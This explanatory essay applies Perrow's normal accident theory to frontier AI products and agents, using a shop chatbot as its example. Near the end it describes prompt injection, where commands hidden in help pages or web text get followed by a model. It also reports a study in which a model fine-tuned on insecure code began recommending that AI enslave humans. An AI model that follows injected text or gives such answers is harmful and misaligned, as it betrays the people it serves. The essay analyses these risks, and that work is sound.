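# Where frontier AI falls on Perrow's chart of interactive complexity and tight coupling

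## Perrow's two dimensions and the accidents they predict

Normal accident theory holds that some technologies have serious accidents that better equipment, training and management cannot wholly prevent. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999), which compares nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams, mines and space missions. He sorted them by two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in sequences that are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden from the people who run it. Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that what happens in one affects the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with a lot of both will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw.

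Perrow asks two questions about a system: how its parts might affect each other in ways its operators do not expect, and how much time a person would have to intervene. His cases mostly involve pipes, valves and engines, and he wrote decades before large AI models, but both questions also apply to a language model inside a bank's software or a program that works through a long task on its own. The answers largely determine where frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models, and the products that companies build on them) belongs on his chart.

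### Three Mile Island

Perrow's theory came out of a single accident. On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost its cooling. A plant of this type has two loops of water. Water in the first loop, kept under high pressure, carries heat from the reactor core to the second loop, where water turns to steam and drives the turbine.

*Book Review Normal Accidents*, written for a course at Ohio University, traces the sequence. Perhaps a cup of water leaked from the seals of a device that cleans the second loop. The leak probably caused a false signal, and two pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started as designed, but they moved no water because a maintenance crew had left the valves on their pipes closed two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two panel lights that could have shown the valves were closed, and no one noticed for eight minutes.

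The reactor shut itself down, but a core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to let water out, then stuck open when it should have closed. The panel light for that valve showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Perrow recounted in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant had added the light after the same valve failed once before, and had chosen a cheap version. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and drained 32,000 gallons, a third of the core's capacity. All four failures (the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve, the misleading light) happened within the first thirteen seconds.

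The operators' next decision looks foolish only to someone who already knows about the stuck valve. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, so they relied on readings from the pressurizer, a surge tank on the first loop, where the level was rising. They had been trained to fear a completely full tank, because without its cushion of steam a pressure shock can burst pipes. So when the emergency system began to force cold water in, they cut the flow to about half. Meanwhile, the core was losing its water. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and at one point the computer printout ran an hour and a half late. More than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credited a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

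In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. That plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built the Three Mile Island reactor, wrote a memo warning about the incident, but it was still being passed between departments when the Three Mile Island accident happened. The firm then quickly told plants to keep the water on. Several months later another plant did so with dangerous results, and the instruction was changed back to something close to the old one.

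That reversal supports Perrow's reading better than the lost memo does, because a lost memo is an ordinary failure of communication. If the operators had simply broken a good rule, restating it should have fixed the problem, and it didn't. The right action depended on which kind of leak they had, and they could not tell which until after they had acted. The President's Commission on the accident still put most of the blame on the operators. Consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission blamed the equipment design, the way the plant presented information, the emergency procedures and the training.

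### Interactive complexity

Perrow called an interaction linear if it is part of the expected production sequence, or if it falls outside that sequence but anyone can see it. For example, a crane operator whose cable snaps above a boiler knows what is about to happen. Complex interactions are those that nobody intended, or that someone intended but people have since forgotten.

*Normal Accidents* opens with an example from everyday life. A coffee pot cracks, the person making coffee runs late and locks the keys inside, the spare key is on loan, the neighbour's car has a bad generator and the buses are on strike. Each failure is minor and has a backup. Perrow's point was that nobody plans for such failures to interact, so nobody expects a cracked coffee pot to make a loaned key matter.

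He listed features that make such surprises more likely, each paired with its linear opposite. The first two columns below give his terms in the encyclopedia entry's short wording.

| Complex systems | Linear systems | An everyday case of the complex kind |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | A bath overflows into the fuse box because the fuse box happens to be underneath |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | One extension lead powers the router, the phone and the burglar alarm |
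| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A car heater takes its warmth from the engine coolant, so a coolant leak also chills the cabin |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | A printer accepts only its maker's cartridges |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | In an old shower, turning the hot tap changes the flow from the cold one |
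| Indirect information | Direct information | A cook reads the oven's dial and has no thermometer inside it |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | A baker's sourdough works most weeks, for reasons the baker cannot give |

Perrow used a tanker accident to show that parts of a system can interact simply because they are close together. The *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi, grazed a wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked through a packing gland around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had linked the tank to the engine room. Hours later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated, thinking the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions came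 from three small, supposedly empty gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

A common-mode connection is one part that serves several others, so its failure affects all of them at once. Chemical plants have many of these connections because they save money. A heat exchanger, for example, saves fuel by using waste heat from one process to heat another. When it fails, both processes go wrong at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together.

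The valve light at Three Mile Island gave only indirect information, and Perrow found the same fault at NORAD, the North American air-defence command. NORAD's equipment sent the command posts a constant test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent chip failed, the zero became a 2. NORAD knew what it had told the equipment to send but had no monitor that showed what actually went out. Bomber crews started their engines, but within three minutes the staff called it a false alarm because neither the satellites nor the radar showed any launch. The interaction was about as bizarre as the one at Three Mile Island, but the NORAD staff had a separate source of information and just enough time to check it.

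Perrow linked limited understanding to transformation processes, such as chemical reactions or nuclear fission, rather than to assembling parts. With many transformation processes, he wrote, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why."

Perrow does not use "complex" to mean "sophisticated". He classed the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since linear interactions predominate in every system, even a nuclear plant. The Ohio review suggests that perhaps 90 per cent of interactions are linear in the dangerous systems and 99 per cent in the others, though these figures should be read as illustrative.

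### Tight coupling

The second list concerns what happens once something has gone wrong. Again the terms are Perrow's.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | An everyday case of each |
|---|---|---|
| Delays in processing not possible | Processing delays possible | Poured concrete sets whether or not the crew is ready; a letter can wait in a tray |
| Invariant sequences | Order of sequences can be changed | A roof has to wait for the walls; errands can go in any order |
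| Only one method to achieve the goal | Alternative methods available | An island with a single bridge; a town with six roads in |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment, personnel | Slack in resources possible | A café with one cook; a canteen with ten |
| Buffers and redundancies designed in, deliberate | Buffers and redundancies available by luck | A falling lift has only the brakes its makers fitted; someone who slips on the stairs can grab whatever is near |
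| Substitutions limited and designed in | Substitutions available by luck | A patient in surgery needs blood of a matching type; a cook without butter can use oil |

The last two rows are the least obvious, and they matter most for recovery. People can improvise in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one they mostly have to rely on safety devices planned in advance, which may be the wrong ones for an accident nobody foresaw. Improvisation is sometimes possible in tightly coupled systems too. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that weren't designed for the job. One failed rather quickly under the radiation, and the other ran for days.

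Health-care organisations can be complex without being tightly coupled. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US government's patient-safety site, says that many would count as complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. A clinic can usually postpone an appointment until it has sorted out confusion over test results, whereas a surgical team halfway through an operation has to finish.

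Coupling can differ a good deal between machines that do the same job. According to Perrow's 1981 article, the steam generators in the Babcock & Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while one rival design allowed 15 minutes and another 30. The faster design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down, which saved the utility from expensive stoppages. The designers had therefore partly traded away the operators' time to think. This is one of the few cases where coupling can be given a number. Perrow lists substitution under both coupling and interactive complexity, an early hint that the two properties would be hard to score separately.

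It is the pairing that does the damage. Complexity means that for some critical period the people in charge do not understand what is going on. Coupling means that the trouble spreads during that period. Give baffled operators a week and they will usually work it out; operators with two minutes can still cope if the failure is one they have drilled for. (The pairing also makes contradictory demands on management, since surprises call for discretion on the spot and speed calls for orders from the centre.)

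### The four corners of the chart

Perrow placed some two dozen technologies and organisations on a chart with one axis running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons accidents, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning, work with recombinant DNA |
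| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, assembly lines, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies (the post office) | Universities, research and development firms, mining, military adventures, multi-goal agencies (welfare departments) |

Rail is tightly coupled because a train cannot swerve or stop quickly, but everybody understands the danger of a stationary train on the line ahead. Dams are similar. When part of a dam gives way, engineers may be unable to stop the failure, but they understand what is happening. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and the manager can stop the line or set the bad units aside.

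Universities are interactively complex but loosely coupled. Teaching, research, hiring and budgets affect each other in ways that no one could map. These interactions do little harm because someone can cover for an absent teacher, the university can retract a bad decision, and students can take most courses in another order. Perrow added that universities value unexpected interactions more than vocational schools do.

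The chart's cells are rough categories. Airways and junior colleges both sit near the middle, and Perrow described mining as fairly loosely coupled and only "a bit more complex" than linear. He placed every system by judgement, and people disagree about whether it can be done by measurement. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled after separation rules and narrow air lanes put some slack between planes.

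### System accidents, component failures and bad management

A system's position on the chart indicates what kinds of accident it is prone to, but doesn't determine how to classify a particular accident. For that, Perrow divided systems into four levels: parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the whole secondary cooling loop) and the system itself. He called trouble an incident if it stays within a part or unit, and an accident if it damages a subsystem or the whole system.

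Accidents come in two kinds, both of which begin with a part failing. In a component-failure accident, there may be several failures, but they are "linked in an anticipated sequence". A system accident, Perrow's technical name for a normal accident, involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* points out that the distinction depends only on whether the system's designers had anticipated the interaction.

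System accidents are a small minority, even at the most complex plants, where most accidents are component failure accidents. When Perrow wrote, US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. He estimated that nine in ten were incidents and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. At the Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan, a strip of zirconium that had been added at a safety committee's insistence, and was missing from the blueprints, tore loose, blocked the coolant and let some of the fuel melt. Perrow classified this as a component failure accident, presumably because every reactor engineer knows how blocked coolant leads to overheated fuel.

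Perrow also excluded the *Challenger* shuttle, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill from his category of system accidents. He thought designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and that all four disasters were "clearly avoidable". On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers who objected were told to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. Perrow attributed this to "the exercise of organizational power", not bureaucratic habit. At Seveso in Italy, where a chemical reactor spread dioxin over the neighbourhood, the owners already knew of the danger and had been paying the neighbours for dead farm animals.

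Bad management explains why preventable failures happen anyway, but it is not a third mechanism alongside the other two. It also makes system accidents more likely, because managers who push for output cause more small failures, which then have more chances to combine.

Three Mile Island fits Perrow's idea of a system accident imperfectly. In the purest case, he wrote, nobody does anything seriously wrong. But the utility had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident and kept them out, against federal rules, and Perrow himself thought that people at every level of the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. He argued that this is fairly normal in complex industry, and that even a diligent company would eventually have had an accident. That may be right, but the accident at Three Mile Island cannot prove what would have happened under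 a diligent company. Owners have the opposite bias. Babcock & Wilcox maintained that a single valve had failed and the operators had then blundered, which would let a company fix the valve, retrain the staff and keep the technology.

"Failure" also needs a broad reading. In the second edition, Perrow discussed Scott Snook's study of two US jets that shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather. Snook called it a normal accident without any failures. Over three years of daily operations, each unit had drifted slightly from the written procedures for sensible local reasons. These small departures did no harm until they combined to cause the shootdown.

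### What "normal" means, and what the chart leaves out

The word "normal" has misled readers since 1984. Perrow meant that the possibility of such accidents is built into the system, and he said he was making no statement about frequency: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He had been less careful in his 1981 article, which counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in American nuclear power before Three Mile Island and told readers to expect about sixteen more within five years. The book's claim is easier to defend but harder to test because it gives no rate. A long period without accidents doesn't refute it, and one spectacular accident doesn't confirm it unless someone shows that the accident was the kind Perrow described.

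The chart also doesn't show catastrophic potential, meaning how many people a system's worst accident could hurt. Perrow reserved the term for enterprises able to kill hundreds of people at once, or to shorten or cripple the lives of thousands or millions more. He counted bystanders and future generations among the possible victims, along with operators and passengers. Dams and continuous-process bakeries share a corner of the chart, but in 1972 the failure of a small industrial dam in West Virginia destroyed the whole community of Buffalo Creek. Space missions are near nuclear plants on the chart, but their accidents mostly threaten the crew. Perrow relied on catastrophic potential as much as on the chart's two dimensions when he advised society to abandon certain technologies.

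Catastrophic potential leads to catastrophe only when other conditions also hold. At Bhopal, a large volume of poisonous gas reached a dense population who lived in flimsy housing, had no warning and did not know what the gas was. By Perrow's figures, between 4,000 and 10,000 people died. By contrast, the 1974 explosion that wrecked the Flixborough chemical works in England happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in America over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions did not hold in any of them. Perrow suspected that the people in charge keep building such systems partly because it is so hard to kill thousands of people at once.

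## How a technology gets its place on the chart, and where AI has been put

Perrow's chart has no units on either axis. In his entry *Accidents, Normal*, he explained some of the placements in a sentence or two each, and gave no score, formula or cut-off for any of them. He claimed only that the chart arranges systems "in a manner that suggests which systems are most vulnerable". He placed the systems by judgement, and not always consistently. The entry opens with a list of complex and tightly coupled systems that includes marine transport, but the chart on the next page puts marine transport on the linear side. Both placements are defensible, since most of what a ship does is easy to follow, but one of Perrow's best illustrations of a complex interaction was an oil tanker that scraped a wreck.

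In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow cautioned that, strictly speaking, only interactions are linear or complex, not whole systems. A system's place far to the right of the chart therefore means that it has a larger share of complex interactions than systems further left, though nobody has counted those shares. Placements also go out of date. Perrow suspected that many production processes began in the complex, tightly coupled corner and left it as designers gained experience, and he considered the jet engine more linear than the piston engine.

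Anyone who adds AI to the chart faces these problems too. A dot labelled "AI" is nearly useless without a date, the reasons for its position and a description of what it stands for.

### Earlier placements of AI

Maas applied the theory to the regulation of AI in 2018, and Chan applied it to loss of control over AI in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) builds on both. It cites Maas on the danger that companies racing to deploy will neglect testing, and Chan on the harm models can do when real data differ from their training data. Both problems cause small failures, which Perrow's accidents require. But neither shows where a system belongs on either axis, because builders can also rush very different technologies, such as dams.

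Bianchi and colleagues plotted current AI in the complex, loosely coupled corner of Perrow's chart, with universities, and future AI in the complex, tightly coupled corner, with nuclear plants.

Their case for complexity is mostly about opacity. Older translation programs worked in separate stages that labelled the parts of speech, swapped the words, and produced the right word endings. Each stage needed its own checks, which stopped errors from travelling further. A modern neural network does the whole job in one pass, without those checks. This fits two items on Perrow's list well, indirect information and limited understanding. They also mention that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). This is weaker evidence, because Perrow did not measure complexity by the number of components.

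They called current AI loosely coupled because few systems chained models together. They submitted the paper in September 2022, so "current AI" means the AI of that autumn. Developers have since begun to chain models routinely to each other and to other software. Even for 2022, the placement is hard to interpret, because a few pages after the chart the paper describes Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as tightly coupled to its speech recogniser, to credit cards and to outside apps. Its examples are children who asked for songs and got pornography, and children who ordered toys without their parents noticing. The two descriptions are compatible only if the dot on the chart represents a model alone and the Alexa passage describes a model plus everything it can reach.

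Bianchi and colleagues also define coupling differently from Perrow, as the extent to which components are interconnected and depend on each other. Perrow looked at how much slack a system has. A toy order passes through several connected services, but there is plenty of slack if the parents can cancel it the next morning. Yet the remedy that Bianchi and colleagues propose fits Perrow's definition better than their own. They imagine a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car, and suggest a screen that asks the user to confirm each operation. The screen would add slack by giving the user time to refuse, but it would leave every connection in place.

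They add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's two dimensions. Availability means that models are easy to get hold of, whereas few organisations can build a reactor or a dam. Points of failure therefore spread around the world, and many more groups have to learn to run a risky technology dependably. Incompleteness means that AI systems usually work only up to a certain level of performance. They ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time. Both properties probably raise the number of accidents, but neither is a reason to move a system on the chart. Availability increases the number of systems without changing any of them, and incompleteness means that parts fail more often, but Perrow already assumed that all parts fail sometimes. The difference in degree still matters, because his theory grew out of plants where a valve sticks once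 in a while, whereas a language model can give wrong answers every day while working as designed.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) presents a method for scoring individual AI applications rather than placing AI as a whole. The analyst picks a target, which is something the AI's output affects, and rates the coupling and complexity around it. The analyst then reads the risk of a system accident from a grid adapted from Perrow's chart.

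| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderately complex | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

They tried it on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. If the target is the robot's movement around the house, coupling is medium because a small change in the furniture can alter its path, and complexity is moderate because the owner may not understand its route, so the risk is medium. If the target is the cleanliness of the floor, the risk is low. Coupling is low and the interactions are linear, since the floor just slowly gets dirty if the robot fails. They estimated the worst damage at a few hundred dollars per robot, but later added a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics.

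The grid is easy to use, but it rates both a dam (high coupling, linear) and a university (low coupling, complex) as medium. Perrow put them in opposite corners because they have different kinds of problems. Williams and Yampolskiy also treat feedback loops as a sign of tight coupling, whereas Perrow listed them under complexity.

Some of their other measures are closer to Perrow's idea of coupling than the coupling score is. These cover how long the AI's output takes to affect the target, to the nearest order of magnitude, and how easily someone could correct a fault or switch to a backup. An engineer can assess both without first agreeing on what "coupling" means.

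### What counts as the system

Most of the disagreement so far comes from drawing the system's boundary in different places. Perrow conceded that people could "argue interminably over the dividing line between part, unit, and subsystem". Williams and Yampolskiy quote him and recommend repeating the analysis with several different boundaries. If an AI helps to run a chemical plant, for example, the analysis will cover different consequences depending on whether the AI's output is taken to be a signal inside a computer, a voltage, the movement of a valve, the flow through a pipe or a change in the reaction further down.

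A customer-service chatbot for an online shop shows how far a placement on the chart can move. The scores below are rough judgements of the kind Perrow made.

| What is inside the line | Interactive complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights** (the file of numbers that training produced) | Hard to score: nobody fully understands the contents, but the file has no other components to affect | Loose: nothing happens until someone runs the file, and anyone can discard the output |
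| **The product** (the model, the shop's instructions and help pages, a filter, the staff behind it) | Moderate to high: an edit to the page on returns may change answers about warranties | Loose: a customer can ask again or telephone, and the shop can correct a wrong answer |
| **The agent with tools** (the same product, now able to issue refunds and change orders) | High: payments, stock and deliveries affect one another through a model whose choices staff cannot fully predict | Tight where an action takes effect before anyone reviews it, loose where staff approve it first |
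| **All deployments of the same model** (thousands of shops, banks and clinics) | High in one respect: one model is a common-mode connection between businesses that have never heard of each other | Tight between each business and the model's provider if it has no substitute ready, mostly loose between one business and another |

A model's weights are a poor candidate for the chart, although much of the argument about whether AI is "complex" is about them. Billions of these numbers affect one another inside the model, but the shop's staff do not operate them. To the staff, the model is a single part that sometimes behaves oddly. That odd behavior matters once the model is connected to something, and it then counts under limited understanding in the product's score.

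The shop can turn its chatbot from a product into an agent without changing the model, by giving it permission to issue refunds, perhaps through a single setting. Suppose the chatbot then misreads an ambiguous help page and refunds 3,000 orders overnight. The money has been sent before staff can step in. If the chatbot were still only a product, it would have given 3,000 customers a wrong answer, which staff could have corrected in the morning with an apology. Requiring a member of staff to approve each refund restores most of the slack, for as long as staff read what they approve.

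On Williams and Yampolskiy's grid, an agent that issues refunds without review would score high on coupling and complex on interactions, which puts it in the cell labelled "catastrophic". That word is absurd for a shop that stands to lose some money. A system's place on the chart is separate from its catastrophic potential. Williams and Yampolskiy do estimate the possible damage separately, but their label blurs the difference.

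Drawing a wider boundary around a system does not always make it look more dangerous. Perrow came to think that his theory suits single systems whose parts are "hard-wired and thus tightly coupled", and that such systems may be only loosely coupled to others. He was impressed by what happened in the year 2000. People had feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail together at midnight and bring down everything that depended on them. Many did fail, but the cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed separately and did not set one another off. Perrow gave much of the credit to repairs made beforehand and to the whole world watching for trouble. Neither safeguard would be in place for an unannounced fault in a model that thousands of businesses share. Y2K is therefore a reason not to assume that all deployments together are tightly coupled, but it is only limited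 evidence that they are loosely coupled.

The choice of boundary also affects whether a failure counts as an accident or only an incident, since Perrow's distinction depends on how much of the system is damaged. A night of wrong refunds is an accident if the system is the chatbot, but may be only an incident if the system is the shop and the chatbot is one unit in it. Similarly, someone who calls AI loosely coupled because people can ignore a chatbot may agree on every fact with someone who calls it tightly coupled because an agent can empty an account, and differ only in where they draw the boundary.

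### Whether anyone can test a placement

A sharper criticism is that the concepts themselves are flawed, so a clear boundary would not fix the problem. Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are so badly defined that it is unclear what it covers, and that in some crucial respects it appears to be wrong. He also complained of "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling".

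Perrow could accept the point about the small category, and more or less did. The complaint about definitions is harder to answer, and the papers on AI support it. They disagree about whether coupling means connection or lack of slack, and about which list feedback loops belong on. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded very much as Perrow had outlined, although he excluded it from his system accidents. Perrow deserves some of the blame for careful readers understanding his theory so differently.

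Vague concepts also make circular reasoning easy. After any bad accident, investigators can find two parts that affected each other in a way nobody had expected and declare that the system was complex all along, but a placement made after the accident has no predictive value.

Hopkins also objected to attempts to rescue the theory by adding interest groups and power. In his view, those additions replace the theory. His objection matters for AI because many explanations of AI accidents mention commercial pressure. If a company skips tests to beat a competitor to market and something breaks, the failure is evidence about the company but doesn't show that the product was complex or tightly coupled.

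Frederick Wolf tried to meet the demand for measurement in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), where he noted that very few people had tested the theory since 1984. According to John Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units joined by pipes, with nodes where they connect and where staff control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, pipes and nodes, together with knowledge of the refining processes, to calculate an index of the largest number of states the plant could be in. He found that refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

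To study coupling, Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, compared the resources available to 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997 with how often they accidentally released hazardous substances, and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01). He concluded that a plant may be tightly coupled because its managers are short of money, and not only because of its chemistry. The same reasoning applies to software. For example, a firm that cuts the team reviewing its chatbot's refunds tightens the coupling even if the code stays the same.

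Perrow welcomed Wolf's early work as effective and as support for his theory. It does support the theory, but less strongly than the title *Normal accident theory validated* implies. Perrow's central claim concerns system accidents, and Wolf counted releases of every kind. If Perrow's estimates for nuclear plants are any guide, nearly all of these were ordinary component failures or smaller incidents. An index built from units and pipes also tends to rise with the size of the plant, and a plant with more pipes has more places to leak. Unless the analysis allowed for size, we would expect much the same pattern even if surprising interactions played no part. Sammarco points out that the index is no use outside refineries. It would be useless for language models, because every one of them can be in an astronomical number of states.

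Sammarco, an engineer at a US government mine-safety laboratory, came closer to the problem of AI by trying to measure the complexity of a computer system from its requirements, before anyone wrote the software. He drew the requirements as a graph in which each variable is a node and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Then he looked for things he could count to represent three of Perrow's attributes.

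He measured how interconnected the parts are by the number of independent paths through the graph, which equals the number of arrows minus the number of nodes plus two. A chain of four nodes has three arrows, which gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. His example of a branching system also has four nodes but seven arrows, which gives 5. The number of arrows leaving a node indicates a common-mode connection, since everything those arrows lead to depends on that node. The number of arrows entering a node shows how many things control it.

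He tested these counts on a simulated system that controls the lights in an office. Thirty-two volunteers each ran three scenarios on a more complex version and on a simpler one, and rated how predictable the system was, how well they could see what it was doing and how usable it was. He discarded four people's answers as unreliable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median predictability ratings in the three scenarios were 2.42, 2.5 and 2.64 for the complex version, and 4.38, 4.67 and 4.95 for the simpler one. Five of the 15 counts he had proposed were related to the ratings.

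This is a modest result, as Sammarco says himself. It covers one system, and the typical volunteer was an engineer. He measured what people found confusing, not whether anything went wrong, and he did not try to measure coupling. But he showed that at least part of what Perrow meant by complexity can be counted in a design. No one can draw such a graph for the inside of a language model, because no one wrote its behaviour down as requirements. It is feasible for the software around the model, where an engineer can list which databases an agent reads and writes, which products depend on one model, and which of several controls can override the others.

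After Hopkins's objection, the chart supports narrower claims than it appears to. Nobody can justify precise coordinates for a chatbot, or say how much more or less complex it is than a chemical plant. Comparisons between two versions of the same thing are much safer. A shop can work out that its chatbot has less slack now that it can issue refunds. Coupling is also easier to pin down than complexity, because it depends partly on how long a fault takes to do harm compared with how long a person needs to notice it and act. Some safety researchers would go further and rebuild the whole approach. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), for example, argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* for a systems approach to safety. People who doubt Perrow's theory can still use his attributes, because each one points to something they can check.

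### Going attribute by attribute

A defensible placement depends on first deciding what counts as the system. For frontier AI, three options cover most of the dispute: a model built into a product, an agent connected to tools, and the many separate systems that rely on the same few models. The weights alone can be left out, since they do nothing until someone deploys them.

Within each boundary, the analyst looks for the feature of the deployment that corresponds to each item on Perrow's two lists. For common-mode connections, the analyst names the part that several others share. For indirect information, the analyst compares what the staff see on their screens with what the system has actually done. For processing delays, the analyst checks how many seconds or hours pass before an action takes effect, and whether anyone can stop it in that time. Limited substitution is on both lists but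 should count only once. It fits better under coupling because it affects recovery.

Some rows will come out linear or loose, and there is no sound way to add the rows up, because nobody knows whether a feedback loop matters more than a missing substitute. A total would hide a guess about their relative weight. It is better to show the rows separately, so that a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. An accident can be evidence for or against the placement only if the analyst has not already used it to fill in the table, so the evidence for each row should come from the design and from ordinary operation.

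## Models built into products: hidden interactions

To a customer, the online shop's chatbot looks like a model with a text box. Someone types "Can I return a kettle I've already used?" and an answer appears a few seconds later. In between, the question passes through several parts, most of them ordinary software. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The shop's own software (the product code) receives the question and adds the earlier messages in the conversation.
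2. It puts the system prompt in front. This is a set of standing instructions from the shop, such as "be polite and never promise a discount", which customers don't see.
3. A search tool finds the passages in the shop's help pages that seem closest to the question and adds them. Engineers call these passages retrieved documents.
4. The product code sends the whole bundle to the company that provides the model. A router there picks a server, and the model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.
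5. A safety filter, often a smaller model, checks the reply and blocks it if it looks harmful.
6. The product code shows the reply to the customer and saves it as part of the conversation.

The shop's engineers could draw this sequence on a whiteboard, and nearly every request follows it. But the parts can also affect one another in ways the drawing would not show.

The system prompt, the help pages and the customer's words all reach the model as one run of text. Markers label each part, and developers train models to give the shop's instructions more weight, but no barrier keeps the parts separate. If a help page includes a line written years ago for telephone staff, such as "always send the caller to the manufacturer first", the model may follow it as an instruction. This can happen by accident, but attackers also cause it deliberately by hiding commands in web pages or reviews, which security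 engineers call prompt injection.

The model can also take in only a limited amount of text. If the marketing team, unaware of this limit, triples the length of the help pages, the product code may drop the oldest messages to make room, including the customer's remark that the kettle was a gift.

The filter can also cause failures. If the shop tuned it on replies from last year's model, a new version may phrase its warnings about boiling water in words that trigger it. Customers then get an apology instead of an answer, and staff look for the fault in the help pages because they changed those last. Saved replies can spread errors too, because a wrong answer about the warranty becomes part of the input for every later answer in that conversation, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written.

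### Scoring the complexity

These scores follow from the design alone. Limited substitution appears later, under coupling.

| Perrow's attribute | In the chatbot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Instructions, help pages and customers' words sit in one stretch of text | Complex, by analogy with physical closeness |
| Common-mode connections | One model answers questions about returns, warranties and deliveries | Complex |
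| Interconnected subsystems | Search results and conversation history compete for the same space | Complex |
| Feedback loops | Earlier replies shape later ones, and customers' ratings may feed into training | Moderate, since a new conversation clears the first loop |
| Multiple and interacting controls | The system prompt, the filter, the product code and the provider's training all steer the reply | Complex |
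| Indirect information | Staff can log what went into the model and what came out, but not why | Mixed |
| Limited understanding | Developers find out what a model does mostly by trying it | Complex |

A careful company could improve some of these rows, for example by keeping full logs or retesting the filter whenever the model changes, but it can do much less about the last row.

### Why the number of parameters is the wrong measure

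Bianchi and colleagues identified real complexity when they cited GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, but parameter count is the wrong measure of it. To produce a token, a computer multiplies and adds the parameters in an order that the designers fixed in advance, so no parameter can alter another or be used out of order. If a model of that size sorted emails into two folders and a clerk checked the results, hardly anything could interact unexpectedly. A much smaller model with retrieved documents, a memory of past customers and two filters would give its operators far more surprises.

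Although engineers plan a model's arithmetic, patterns that nobody designed combine inside it to produce an answer. A critic could fairly call these the hidden interactions Perrow had in mind, but the table already counts them under limited understanding. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of how little engineers understand, because they can't work out a model's behaviour from its weights even when the model is small.

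When developers retrain a model, this opacity starts to cause interactions between things that people do control. A developer who wants warmer replies can't adjust warmth directly. Training changes many parameters at once, and the same parameters also produce the model's medical answers and computer code. Changes that two teams make for different reasons can therefore affect each other through these shared parameters, even though neither team touched the other's work.

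### Fine-tuning on bad code

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how far such a side effect can reach. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

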